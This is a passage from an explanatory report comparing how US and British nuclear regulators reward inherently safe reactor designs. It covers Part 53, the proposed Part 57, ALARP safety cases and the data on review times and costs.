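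Supporters of the new rules blame this mismatch for much of the trouble with licensing. *Part 53*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, calls the mismatch "a persistent source of delay, uncertainty, and regulatory friction". Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, likewise said in Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* that the agency needed something more flexible and less focused on large water-cooled reactors.

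Congress ordered the new licensing route, Part 53, in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. The NRC (2026) counted 915 separate comments on its 2024 draft. When it announced the final rule in March 2026, the NRC (2026) said applicants would "no longer need to seek exemptions" from requirements based on water-cooled reactors.

NuScale's design may be an exception to that promise. eCFR's *Subpart C* (2026) requires every Part 53 plant to be able to stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped after any event in its licensing analysis. Criterion 27 was less explicit about this, so NuScale could dispute it. A reactor whose chain reaction might restart a day after shutdown could need an exemption under the new rule too, unless the NRC accepted the operators' ability to add boron.

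### What Part 53 asks of every plant

Part 53 sets the same dose limits for every plant. In a design basis accident the limit is 25 rem, the whole-body figure that Kairos had to meet for Hermes. It applies at the edge of the exclusion area over any two hours, and at the outer edge of the low population zone while the radioactive cloud passes. A safer design can meet the limits with less equipment.

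For other accidents, the applicant proposes its own measure of the plant's overall risk and a target for it, and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable. Several commenters warned that this freedom could bring back the uncertainty the rule was meant to remove. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted to keep the requirement but give the NRC ways to turn approved measures into guidance for later applicants. The NRC answered that its existing health goals, which limit the added risk of early death and fatal cancer, remain one acceptable choice. An applicant that wants certainty will probably use those goals, and one that proposes something new will have to argue for it much as it would for an exemption.

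The applicant must also search systematically for what could go wrong, including equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards. The NRC's 2024 draft was stricter about the method, but the final rule allows a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination. This helps a reactor with few parts, for which a full PRA might be excessive. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years.

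NEI suggested that a bounding analysis could help assess defence in depth. The NRC agreed, provided the applicant also uses a PRA or another systematic evaluation, because pessimistic assumptions can hide which risks matter most. So Kairos's maximum hypothetical accident would not be enough by itself under Part 53.

The rule sorts equipment into the three classes that TerraPower used, and only the safety-related class must always meet the NRC's full quality assurance criteria. NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's summary of the rule, lists two other requirements that the NRC dropped. Applicants don't have to apply the single failure criterion, which was the issue NuScale and the staff took to the Commission in the block valve case. They also don't have to separately assess the impact of a large aircraft, because the NRC thinks the wider analysis of hazards and security covers it.

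Part 53 requires as much proof as the older rules. Applicants must still demonstrate each design feature, evaluate how heat, radiation and chemical reactions will affect important equipment as it ages, and qualify their computer codes for the conditions they model. Oklo's first application fell short on several of these points.

### Can a plant rely on one inherent feature?

Part 53 replaces the single failure criterion with a broader rule on defence in depth. The safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", to deal with the range of accidents outside the design basis analysis. A single component may fail as long as the plant has another way to cope.

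NEI wanted the NRC to delete this section, arguing that it prescribes a method instead of a result. NEI cited the 2019 decision on NuScale's block valves, in which the Commission told the staff not to apply fixed rules where risk information makes them unnecessary. The NRC refused. Under the older rules, detailed requirements for each layer of a water-cooled plant provide defence in depth. Part 53 has few such requirements, so without a general rule an applicant could propose a plant that prevents accidents but has nothing to limit their effects.

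The Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC to extend the ban on relying on a single feature to design basis accidents. It also thought applicants should be allowed to rely solely on an inherent characteristic only if tests showed that it was at least as reliable as an engineered system. The NRC rejected the first request. On the second, it agreed that credit should have limits but left the text unchanged because the rule already requires applicants to demonstrate inherent characteristics and compensate for uncertainty about them.

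The NRC explained in its answer that the words "engineered design feature" don't rule out credit for inherent characteristics, so an applicant might argue that the ban doesn't apply to, say, the expansion of a hot core. The rule also allows proof by analysis alone, although the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted tests. But Part 53 defines defence in depth as two or more independent layers, none relied on exclusively, and an applicant that offered only one inherent feature would have trouble meeting that definition. The practical limit will probably depend on the first few reviews.

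### Operators, guards and distance from towns

Some of the relief in Part 53 is available only to plants with particular safety features. The clearest case concerns operators. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets five criteria for a plant that can deal with accidents without human help:

1. It meets the dose and risk limits without relying on anyone to act.
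2. The risk assessment shows that it also meets the limits for each kind of accident without human action.
3. An analysis of its safety functions shows that none depends on an action by a person.
4. It relies only on features that credible human errors can't disable, and that nobody has to operate by hand when equipment fails.
5. Defence in depth doesn't depend on any important human action.

The plant can then use operators who work under a general licence, which applies automatically to people who meet its conditions, so the NRC doesn't have to license each operator individually. Oklo had wanted this kind of relief for its "onsite monitors".

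The fourth criterion is the most demanding because it covers mistaken actions as well as failures to act. A plant can therefore run without operator action and still fail to qualify. In a NuScale plant, an operator could make an accident worse by pushing diluted water into the core. Inherent features, such as the expansion of hot metal, have an advantage here because an operator can't switch them off the way they could close a valve.

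The security rule works in a similar way. Under eCFR's *Subpart J* (2026), the owner looks for combinations of equipment that attackers could destroy to give people off site more than 25 rem. It must include cyberattacks and can't assume that its guards would win. What it finds determines what it has to provide:

- If no such combination exists, even without help from guards or operators, the owner is exempt from the rest of this sabotage rule.
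- If people have to act to prevent the release, the owner needs security plans that make sure they can.
- If attackers could cause the release, the owner needs a full protection programme, although it may rely on local police for the armed response if barriers delay the attackers for long enough.

Passive cooling doesn't guarantee the exemption, because an explosive can break the pipes of a gravity-driven loop even though the loop needs no power. A small amount of radioactive material is better protection because attackers can't add to it. eCFR's *§ 53.860 Security programs* (2026) still requires every owner, exempt or not, to protect its nuclear material according to its type, enrichment and quantity, and to run access and cybersecurity programmes. The 25 rem threshold is high. An owner could keep the exemption even if a successful attack would give neighbours 20 rem, four times the top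 of the range at which the EPA advises sheltering or evacuation.

Siting is less closely tied to safety. The standard rule requires the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone. For a zone like Hermes's, which ends 800 metres from the reactor building, this would be about 1.1 kilometres. A reactor with lower accident doses can have a smaller zone and so be closer to a town. Part 53 also lets the NRC accept a more populated site after comparing the risks to society with the benefits. This may help a small, safe reactor that heats a city, but a strong need for electricity could also count in favour of a reactor that is no safer than others.

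### What the proposed Part 57 offers

Part 53 has to work for large and complicated reactors as well as small ones. In April 2026 the NRC proposed a separate route, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk. It also borrows from the rules for research and test reactors, as several commenters had suggested for designs with low accident doses. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, an applicant must pass two numerical tests:

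- An accident must give a person at the site boundary no more than 1 rem. The applicant can base this on either a maximum hypothetical accident or a maximum credible one.
- The reactor must contain no more than 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium.

The NRC would also look at six attributes of the design, including how it removes heat, retains fission products and resists attack. In return, a qualifying reactor would get relief on many subjects at once:

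| Subject | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Emergency planning | No defined zone |
| Operators | A general licence, if nobody has to act to keep the dose within 1 rem |
| Control room | Remote or autonomous operation possible |
| Security | Lighter, if an attack would stay below set doses without anyone intervening |
| Quality assurance | A programme approved by industry, as at research reactors |
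| Inspection | Targeted visits instead of a full-time resident inspector |
| Environmental review | No separate environmental study, if the site and plant meet set conditions |
| Later copies | Some construction before the permit |

For emergency planning, this goes further than 10 CFR 50.160, under which the applicant still has to calculate a zone.

The proposed Part 57 would also let applicants redefine terms such as "safety-related" if their safety analysis justifies it. In 2020, Oklo redefined that term and based its case on a maximum credible accident, two of the choices that the NRC staff questioned. Part 57 would permit both, but applicants would still have to justify them, which Oklo had not done to the staff's satisfaction.

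Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to consider general licences for microreactors. The NRC disagreed with commenters who suggested that the smallest reactors shouldn't count as licensed facilities at all, and its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) explains why. Other rules already require controls on as little as a kilogram of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, and any reactor would need more than that. A badly controlled chain reaction can also raise radiation, temperature and pressure very quickly, even in a small core. The NRC therefore proposed a general licence only for some construction work, and only for copies of a design it has already approved.

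### Why the NRC added a mass limit

The limit on fuel mass applies in addition to the 1 rem limit on dose to anyone at the reactor's boundary. Beveridge & Diamond's summary describes the mass limit as an extra measure of defence in depth, meant to favour small designs with little material to release and little decay heat.

The two tests can fail for different reasons. The dose comes from a long calculation, which may leave out an accident or overestimate how well the fuel retains fission products. Anyone can check the mass of the fuel without trusting that calculation. This check is especially useful because the same low dose would help to justify having no emergency zone, fewer guards and less strictly licensed operators, so one error in the calculation could remove several layers of protection at once.

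The dose test also depends on the site. If the dose falls with distance as assumed in the NuScale example, an owner that bought enough land to double the distance to its boundary would reduce the dose there by about 65%. A reactor that gave 2.5 rem at the old boundary would give less than 0.9 rem at the new one, so it would now pass without being any safer. Buying land has no effect on the mass limit.

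Mass is a crude measure of danger, though, because decay heat and short-lived fission products depend mainly on the reactor's power, and some reactors get much more power from each tonne of fuel than others. The next table applies the decay heat formula from the first section to invented values for a 10-tonne core.

| Heat per tonne of fuel | Total heat | Decay heat after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 100 MW | 0.47 MW |
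| 40 MW | 400 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 100 MW | 1,000 MW | 4.7 MW |

The middle value is close to that of a large water-cooled reactor. The limit could therefore admit a core with more than twice the power of NuScale's first module, if it also passed the dose test. It could exclude a less powerful reactor whose core is heavy for the power it produces. The limit applies to each reactor, but an applicant could ask to put any number of identical reactors on one site.

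The NRC asked for comments on replacing the limit with a test of performance. A limit on power or on the amount of fission products would match the hazard more closely and be almost as easy to check. A second calculated dose would be a poor replacement because it could contain the same mistakes as the first.

### Six to twelve months, under certain conditions

The NRC expects Part 57 to let it issue an operating licence 6 to 12 months after accepting an application. This estimate is based on an application complete enough to need no formal questions, construction on schedule and a quick end to any legal challenge. Even Kairos, which prepared thoroughly, received three formal requests for information about the safety of Hermes. The first reactor of a new design will probably take longer, while later copies could come close to the estimate.

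To get a construction permit and operating licence together, a company would also have to submit the final design and complete operating programmes at the start. Kairos, TerraPower and Dow all received permits while important tests and analyses were unfinished. Part 57 would avoid the regulator discovering a serious fault after the plant is built, but the company would have to pay for the complete design before it knew whether it could build anything.

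The best argument for Part 57 is that small reactors have little output over which to spread review fees. NEI forecast that NuScale would pay roughly $70 million in review fees on a design for plants of up to 600 MW. The same fees for one reactor like Oklo's first Aurora would come to about $47 million per megawatt of electricity, which no customer would pay. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* describes the proposal as a test of whether the NRC can "match regulatory burden to actual risk". Several microreactor developers said within days that they planned to seek NRC licences, according to Canary Media.

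The NRC (2026) estimates that the rule would save industry and the agency $3.76 billion if future savings are discounted at 7% a year, or $11.84 billion at 3%, mainly through fewer exemption requests and shorter reviews. The estimates differ so much because much of the savings would come far in the future. The savings also depend on many companies applying.

### Evidence from government reactors

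In October 2026 the NRC finished its rule on reactors that the DOE or the Department of War has already authorised. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Executive Order 14300. The NRC planned to publish the rule in the last week of October, to take effect 30 days later. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that the NRC issued guidance on selected basic topics on 23 November.

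The executive order called for the NRC to look only at new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. An applicant can use an earlier authorisation as evidence that its safety features work, but must explain how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and address any differences in the design, site or hazards. The NRC still makes its own safety findings.

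A running reactor could provide better evidence for inherent and passive features than a scale model or a computer code, because it shows how heat, flow and the chain reaction affect each other. EBR-II provided such evidence for sodium-cooled designs. But a demonstration reactor that runs for a year or two provides little evidence about the condition of valves, fuel or steel after decades of use. A remote government site may also have different earthquake hazards and far fewer people nearby than a commercial site.

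### When every reactor gets relief

Executive Order 14300 also makes it harder for licensing to reward safer designs. It directed the NRC to revise all its regulations and to decide on new reactors of any design within 18 months. The NRC's first review of NuScale took 41 months. If a large plant that depends on pumps can get a decision in 18 months, a microreactor developer gains only 6 to 12 months from its simpler design.

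The new and proposed rules mix relief that depends on the design with relief that doesn't:

| Change | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Operators under a general licence (Part 53) | Plants that need no human action in an accident |
| Exemption from the sabotage rule (Part 53) | Plants that attackers can't use to cause a large dose, even without guards |
| Part 57, if adopted | Reactors that pass the 1 rem and 10-tonne tests |
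| No single failure criterion or separate aircraft assessment | Any plant licensed under Part 53 |
| Evidence from government reactors | Any design with a suitable authorisation |
| Decision within 18 months | Every new reactor |

The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal, which Patel thought might be the agency's most consequential overhaul in a generation, would add tiered siting rules and alternatives to some fixed criteria. The tiers could favor safer designs if the NRC based them on how much harm a reactor could do. The alternatives would help any applicant that could justify one, including the owner of a large conventional plant.

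The order also asked the NRC to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires owners to reduce doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. The NRC removed direct references to the principle from the final version of Part 53 after NEI and others pointed out that the agency's general radiation standards, in Part 20, already cover it. This changes little by itself, but if the NRC also dropped the principle from Part 20, it would no longer apply to Part 53 plants. The principle mostly affects routine doses to workers and neighbours, so dropping it would benefit all plants and give designers less reason to do better than the limit.

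Supporters can reply that the NRC should care about results. If pumps and a strong building keep doses as low as passive cooling does, the owner deserves the same treatment, and a regulator that favoured one technology might discourage a better one. This argument is good if the calculated doses are equally reliable. But a plant with little radioactive material can do only limited harm even if its analysts have made a mistake, and a rule based on calculated dose gives no credit for that. The NRC's proposed mass limit does give credit for it, though crudely, as do the operator and sabotage rules, which are based on what happens when operators fail or someone attacks the plant.

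The operator and sabotage rules may also matter more to a vendor than a quick review, because a faster licence saves money once, while needing fewer guards and operators saves the owner money every year the plant runs.

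## Britain: inherent safety as a duty argued in a safety case

British law requires every nuclear operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If a plant contains a hazard that the designer could have removed, the operator has to explain why it is still there. Under US rules, a designer can seek relief for removing a hazard but may also keep it, provided it is controlled well enough to meet the requirements.

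### The legal duty

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually describe this duty as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The duty covers accidents as well as the routine doses that the American principle of "as low as reasonably achievable" mostly affects.

The test of gross disproportion comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, explains the test to inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide from October 2025. An operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. It can count the money, time and trouble a measure would take, but ONR doesn't consider whether the operator can afford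 the measure.

The operator answers in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to nuclear site licences, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), and condition 23 requires an adequate safety case. American applicants write long safety reports too, but much of the content is meant to show that they meet detailed rules or deserve an exemption. British law mostly sets the goal and leaves the operator to choose the method. The duty continues after the plant opens, and at least every ten years or so the operator has to compare the plant with modern standards and look for improvements.

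A safety case protects people only if its writers look hard for ways they might be wrong. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. The designers of a reactor sold as "inherently safe" could easily make the same mistake. ONR's older guide to safety cases has an appendix on the Nimrod review.

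### What ONR's principles say

Inspectors judge a safety case against ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), last revised in 2020. Principle EKP.1 makes an inherently safe design the "underpinning safety aim" for any nuclear facility, as far as its purpose allows. ONR defines inherent safety much as the IAEA does and gives the example of a criticality-safe vessel, such as a tank too narrow for the liquid inside to sustain a chain reaction. Designers can move towards this aim by using less harmful material, keeping it in a less dangerous physical state, or storing less energy.

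A power reactor can't be fully inherently safe, because decay heat always remains. Where a hazard can't be removed, ONR wants faults to move the plant towards a safer state, or at least to worsen its condition only slowly.

Principle EKP.5 then ranks the measures that control the remaining hazards, with the best first:

1. passive measures
2. active equipment that starts automatically
3. active equipment that someone has to start
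4. administrative measures, such as operating procedures
5. measures that reduce the harm from an accident, such as filters

A designer may still add measures lower on the list as extra layers of defence. The principles are guidance, so an operator can choose another approach if it shows that the result is equally safe.

ONR also separates inherent from passive safety more sharply than most vendors do, which affects what a designer has to build. Inspectors expect the operator to identify every safety function the plant needs and to class equipment by the importance of the function it performs. A hazard that doesn't exist requires no safety function or equipment, whereas a passive cooling loop still performs a vital function and so normally belongs in the top class.

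### An oil fire, with invented numbers

Suppose a designer uses flammable hydraulic oil to move valves in a room that also contains cables for the reactor's cooling systems. A fire could destroy the cables and lead to a release, so the designer adds automatic sprinklers. An inspector would work through the alternatives in order:

1. **Remove the hazard.** Could the valves use a fluid that doesn't burn? ONR's guide gives this substitution as an example of eliminating a hazard.
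2. **Reduce it.** Could they work with less oil?
3. **Control it passively.** Could a fire-resistant wall separate the oil from the cables?
4. **Control it actively.** If the plant still needs sprinklers, how reliable are they, and what happens if they go off by mistake and soak the cables?

On the last point, the designer can't simply claim that the sprinklers will almost never fail. For a fault that disables several similar devices at once, ONR generally accepts no figure better than one failure in 100,000 demands, and it may set the limit at one in 1,000 for a complex or novel system.

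The designer then has to justify keeping the oil. Suppose that, even with the sprinklers, a fire would cause a release once in 100,000 years and do £10 billion of harm. That averages £100,000 a year, or £6 million over a 60-year life if future harm counts as much as present harm. If the safer fluid costs an extra £15 million, that is 2.5 times the benefit.

Whether 2.5 is "grossly" disproportionate is a matter of judgement. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. The designer could keep the oil if the factor were two but would have to replace it if the factor were ten. ONR says the law gives no definitive figure, and ONR doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument.

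Changing the fluid might cost £2 million while the valves are still being designed and £80 million after construction. The second figure is 13 times the benefit, so the operator might lawfully keep a hazard that the designer should have removed years earlier. ONR therefore expects designers to compare options throughout the design, beginning with the safest.

Small reactors receive a kind of credit through the same arithmetic. If the fire could do only £100 million of harm, the benefit of removing the oil would drop to £60,000, and even the £2 million change would cost 33 times its benefit. A designer who has already cut the radioactive inventory can therefore reject many further safeguards without asking for an exemption.

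### How ONR assessed the BWRX-300

Before a company chooses a British site, it can request a Generic Design Assessment, in which the regulators look for problems with the design. GE Vernova Hitachi requested one for the BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor that would produce about 870 MW of heat and 300 MW of electricity. Water circulates through the core without pumps. After a shutdown, isolation condensers can turn the reactor's steam back into water, much as NuScale's condensers do.

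ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) covers a year's work on 21 topics. ONR had already assessed a related reactor, the UK ABWR, so it concentrated on what was new, including the isolation condensers. It agreed that the passive features simplified the design and reduced its reliance on active systems and operators. It also raised three "regulatory observations" about leaks that cannot be isolated, the diversity of the control and instrumentation systems, and decommissioning. The company had to answer them with a plan of work.

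The first is a difficult case for this kind of passive cooling, because an isolation condenser recycles steam that stays in the system but can't replace water that escapes through a hole. Isolation valves, which GE Vernova lists among the plant's engineered safety features, can close off a broken pipe, but not if the break is between the valve and the reactor. The operator then has to show both that the condensers remove heat and that the core stays covered.

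Diversity matters because two protection systems with the same design can fail from the same fault. Under ONR's principles, a plant needs at least two independent measures if such faults prevent one system from being reliable enough. This concern also applies to passive cooling, which may depend on a signal to open a valve, as in the AP1000.

ONR considered the company's plans for all three issues credible and found no "fundamental shortfall", meaning nothing that could stop it from permitting construction. But it listed several areas that would need more evidence, analysis or modelling. ONR's principles call for a physical demonstration that each item of equipment important to safety works in the conditions the safety case describes, whereas the American rules can allow analysis alone. ONR's principles also call for reliability claims that take novelty into account.

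ONR also noticed that parts of the submission cited NRC requirements without explaining what they contributed to safety in Britain. A vendor therefore can't rely on credit it has earned from the NRC and has to make the underlying argument again to ONR.

The company doesn't plan to continue to the detailed third step, so a future operator will have to provide the missing evidence for a particular site. ONR warned that by then the design might be too mature to change without significant cost and delay. This is the same problem as with the oil fire, but on a larger scale, and the vendor's wish for one standard design worldwide makes it worse.

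The Xe-100 will soon present ONR with a harder case. In September 2026 the government told British regulators to start assessing the design, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The NRC permitted the Xe-100 at Long Mott without a pressure-tight building. A British operator that met every dose target without such a building would still have to explain why adding one was not reasonably practicable.

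### Relief for some designers, or a duty on all of them

The American approach gives a vendor a reason to choose inherent safety only if the relief is worth more than the work of obtaining it. A vendor that chooses pumps and diesel generators never has to discuss the alternatives. Relief based on a threshold also gives vendors no reason to reduce doses below that threshold, so under the proposed Part 57 a design that keeps doses to 0.9 rem gets the same relief as one that keeps them to 0.1 rem.

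The British duty also applies to designs that rely on pumps, but it hasn't excluded them. ONR has accepted four designs since 2012, and only one, the AP1000, relies mainly on passive safety. An operator can satisfy ONR with active systems if it has good reasons for them. The duty is useful mainly because it forces designers to write those reasons down, so that an inspector can challenge them.

The main weakness of the British approach is that the argument has no obvious end. Under one of the numerical levels in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, accidents that give someone off site 10 to 100 rem should together happen no more than once in 1,000 years. This looks looser than the American target in NEI 18-04, which allows a single group of sequences to give 25 rem once in 10,000 years. But a British operator that meets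 ONR's level still has to look for reasonable improvements, and it can't be sure in advance which ones an inspector will find reasonable.

This uncertainty encourages operators to write longer safety cases. In November 2025 a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister concluded that nuclear regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), in which ONR describes its response, reports the taskforce's finding that safety cases had become longer and more complex. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* objects on safety grounds that very large safety cases serve the regulator more than the operator, and that people avoid revising them because doing so reopens settled questions.

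Inherent safety ought to help here, since a plant with fewer hazards needs less explanation. But an operator will benefit little if cautious engineers and inspectors still ask for as much documentation.

The gross disproportion test is also in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, notes that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". If operators only had to show that costs exceeded benefits, the designer in the example could keep the oil if removing it would cost 1.1 times the benefit. That would shorten the argument but weaken the pressure to remove hazards, especially where the benefit is hard to estimate.

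The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only ten had made significant progress by the end of September. ONR has made progress on some of its own documents. In June it issued guidance meant to make safety cases "a practical tool" again (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). It also lets a company that repeats a design use the earlier plant as a template, generally without reopening old arguments about cost and risk.

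The draft principles are about half as long as the current ones but keep the aim of inherent safety and the preference for passive measures. The larger change is a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements. The level for an individual's risk of death from accidents at a plant is one in a million per year. The operator's legal duty would continue below it, but designers would at last know at what level ONR was likely to stop asking for more.

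That would bring Britain closer to the American system, with a similar risk that an operator could reach the level through an optimistic calculation rather than a very safe design. ONR would therefore apply the level only where the estimate is credible. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final text. As of early December, the older edition still appears to be in force.

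## What licensing rewarded across the cases

British designers have to justify keeping a hazard, while the NRC rewards designers who remove one, mostly by relaxing a requirement. The table compares what applicants claimed, what they received and how long the regulator took. Most review times run from acceptance of the application to the end of the staff's safety review. The exceptions are the AP1000 (application to certification), Oklo (application to denial) and the zone method (submission to approval).

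| Case | Feature claimed | Evidence accepted | Requirement relaxed | Condition attached | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Cooling by gravity and natural circulation | Scale-model tests of the whole cooling system | Safety-related pumps and diesel generators | Availability controls on the backups | 46 months |
| NuScale, first design | Cooling without electricity | Valve tests and accident analysis | Safety-related power, number of operators | No fuel failure if the reactor restarts; three matters left open | 41 months |
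| NuScale zone method | Small or very rare releases | A way to calculate the zone, but no plant's results | 10-mile emergency zone | Eight, including checks on earthquake strength | About 7 years |
| Oklo's first Aurora | No credible release | Not enough for a finding | None | None | 22 months |
| Hermes | Fuel and salt that hold fission products | Furnace tests and a bounding dose calculation | Pressure-tight containment | Operating limits and nine research tasks | 18 months |
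| Kemmerer | Low-pressure sodium and passive cooling | EBR-II's record and preliminary analysis | Pressure-tight containment, assumed meltdown | Proof due with the operating licence | 18 months |
| Long Mott | Fuel that holds fission products | Fuel tests and preliminary analysis | Pressure-tight containment | Site data and final design still due | 17 months |
| BWRX-300 in Britain | Passive condensers | Plans and early analysis | None | Three issues to resolve | 12 months |

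The relief in the table concerns equipment, buildings, staff and land. The NRC has rarely offered a shorter review for a simple design. Its older generic schedules did allow six months less for reactors not cooled by water than for water-cooled ones, because the staff assumed that some would be less complex. NEI objected that a small water-cooled reactor could be just as safe. The NRC staff attributed Hermes's 21-month schedule to the quality of the application and the early discussions with Kairos, and did not mention the reactor's simplicity.

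### NuScale and a conventional design

There is a good argument that simple designs should be quicker to review. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) found that inherent and passive features, "if actualized", could make the main safety functions simpler and more reliable. *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021) argued that the length of a review should match the risks of the technology. It called for advanced reactor reviews of one to three years, since reviews of large plants had often taken five years or more.

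The APR1400, a large Korean water-cooled reactor that relies mainly on pumps in an accident, allows a rough test. Its vendor, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), applied for certification two years before NuScale did. NRC's *APR1400 Application Review Schedule* gives the application date, and the Nuclear Energy Institute counted the NRC staff's questions and audits up to November 2017.

| | APR1400 | NuScale's first design |
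|---|---|---|
| Electrical output | One reactor of about 1,400 MW | Up to twelve modules of 50 MW |
| Application | December 2014 | December 2016 |
| Planned staff review | 44 months | 42 months |
| Actual staff review | 42 months | 41 months |
| Questions by November 2017 | 2,378 in 2.9 years | 1,111 in 0.9 years |
| Audits by November 2017 | 29 | 22 |
| Staff hours | No separate figure | Over 250,000, according to NuScale |
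| NRC fees | No final figure | $67 to $77 million forecast, including early discussions |

The two reviews took almost the same time, as the NRC had planned. A team with a 42-month schedule tends to use most of it, so staff hours measure the work better. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports that six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours, with an average of 179,395. NuScale's figure is close to the top of that range and about 40% above the average, although the design had only a third as many safety systems as a large plant.

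That average includes reviews from the 1990s, when the NRC asked for less detail. The Nuclear Energy Institute's figures for older designs, adjusted to 2017 dollars, help to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the design:

| Design | Main accident cooling | Year of application | NRC review cost | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | Active | 1987 | $32.1 million | 2,317 |
| System 80+ | Active | 1989 | $24.1 million | 532 |
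| AP600 | Passive | 1992 | $41.0 million | 5,005 |
| AP1000, with a later amendment | Passive | 2002 | $55.4 million | 7,022 |
| ESBWR | Passive | 2005 | $78.4 million | 7,345 |
| US EPR, suspended | Active | 2007 | $90.6 million | 8,055 |
| US-APWR, unfinished | Active | 2007 | $94.8 million | 9,044 |

From the AP600 onwards, each application cost more to review than the one before it, whether the cooling was active or passive. The AP600, the first passive design, cost 46% more to review than the average of the two active designs from around the same time. The AP1000 and ESBWR cost less to review than the two active designs submitted after them, but that may reflect the rise in review costs over time.

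NuScale's forecast fees were about a fifth lower than the review costs of those last two active designs, even though the NRC had not finished reviewing them. This is the best evidence in the figures that a simpler design reduces review work. The saving is much smaller than the industry expected from a plant with a third as many safety systems, and the forecast was made early in the review.

### Why the comparison is blurred

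The APR1400 was easier to review in one important way, because it evolved from the System 80+, which the NRC had already certified. NuScale's design was the first of its kind. If its review took as long as the APR1400's, its simplicity may have made up for its novelty, but the data can't distinguish this from the possibility that simplicity made little difference.

The two applicants also handled their reviews differently. The NRC had refused an earlier APR1400 application in December 2013, so KHNP had a year to fix the gaps before the review period started again. Power Magazine reported that during the review, KHNP's engineers met NRC staff late in the Korean evening and often sent follow-up information by the next American morning. NuScale was slower to answer and changed its design during its review.

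Comparing more recent reviews raises the same difficulty. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists the planned and actual length of several reviews, and how far each came in under its estimate of staff time and other resources:

| Review | Planned | Actual | Resources saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 21 months | 18 months | 6% |
| Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months | 43% |
| NuScale, second design | 24 months | 22 months | 8% |
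| Kemmerer | 27 months | 18 months | 11% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 months | 10 months | 29% |

The Kemmerer review took a third less time than planned but used only 11% fewer resources, so the NRC mostly did the planned work faster. The Hermes 2 review, by contrast, required less work because the staff could reuse the first Hermes review. In these figures, repeating a design saved far more effort than anything that can be traced to inherent safety.

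Kemmerer's review also took 18 months, the same as the review of Hermes, a test reactor that has a twenty-fourth of Kemmerer's heat output and falls under more flexible rules. The NRC accepted the Kemmerer application before the ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024, and finished its review after the executive order of May 2025 had set an 18-month limit for every new reactor. The NRC scheduled 18 months for Long Mott from the start. The review of the submarine plant also finished early, so the improvement wasn't confined to advanced commercial reactors.

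Much of a licensing schedule has little to do with the reactor. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) traces many of the longest steps to choices the Commission controls, such as the format of hearings, the scope of ACRS reviews and the order in which managers and lawyers check documents. The NRC can change all of these regardless of a plant's design.

Some of the work may also have shifted to before the review officially started. GAO (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites NRC guidance that early engagement can shorten a review by at least six months. This is a real benefit if the NRC and the applicant settle problems sooner. But NEI warned in 2021 against letting early discussions become a hidden extension of the review. NuScale began talking with the NRC in 2008, almost nine years before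 it applied.

The NRC has carried out two of GAO's four recommendations, on guidance for early engagement and for dealing with the ACRS, according to GAO's tracking page, *Nuclear Power* (2023). In April 2026, the NRC declined to write procedures for incomplete applications, such as Oklo's, because it thinks it is unlikely to accept another. GAO still wants the procedures because new designs often change during a review. Without them, the developer of a novel reactor has to finish more work before it learns how long the review will take.

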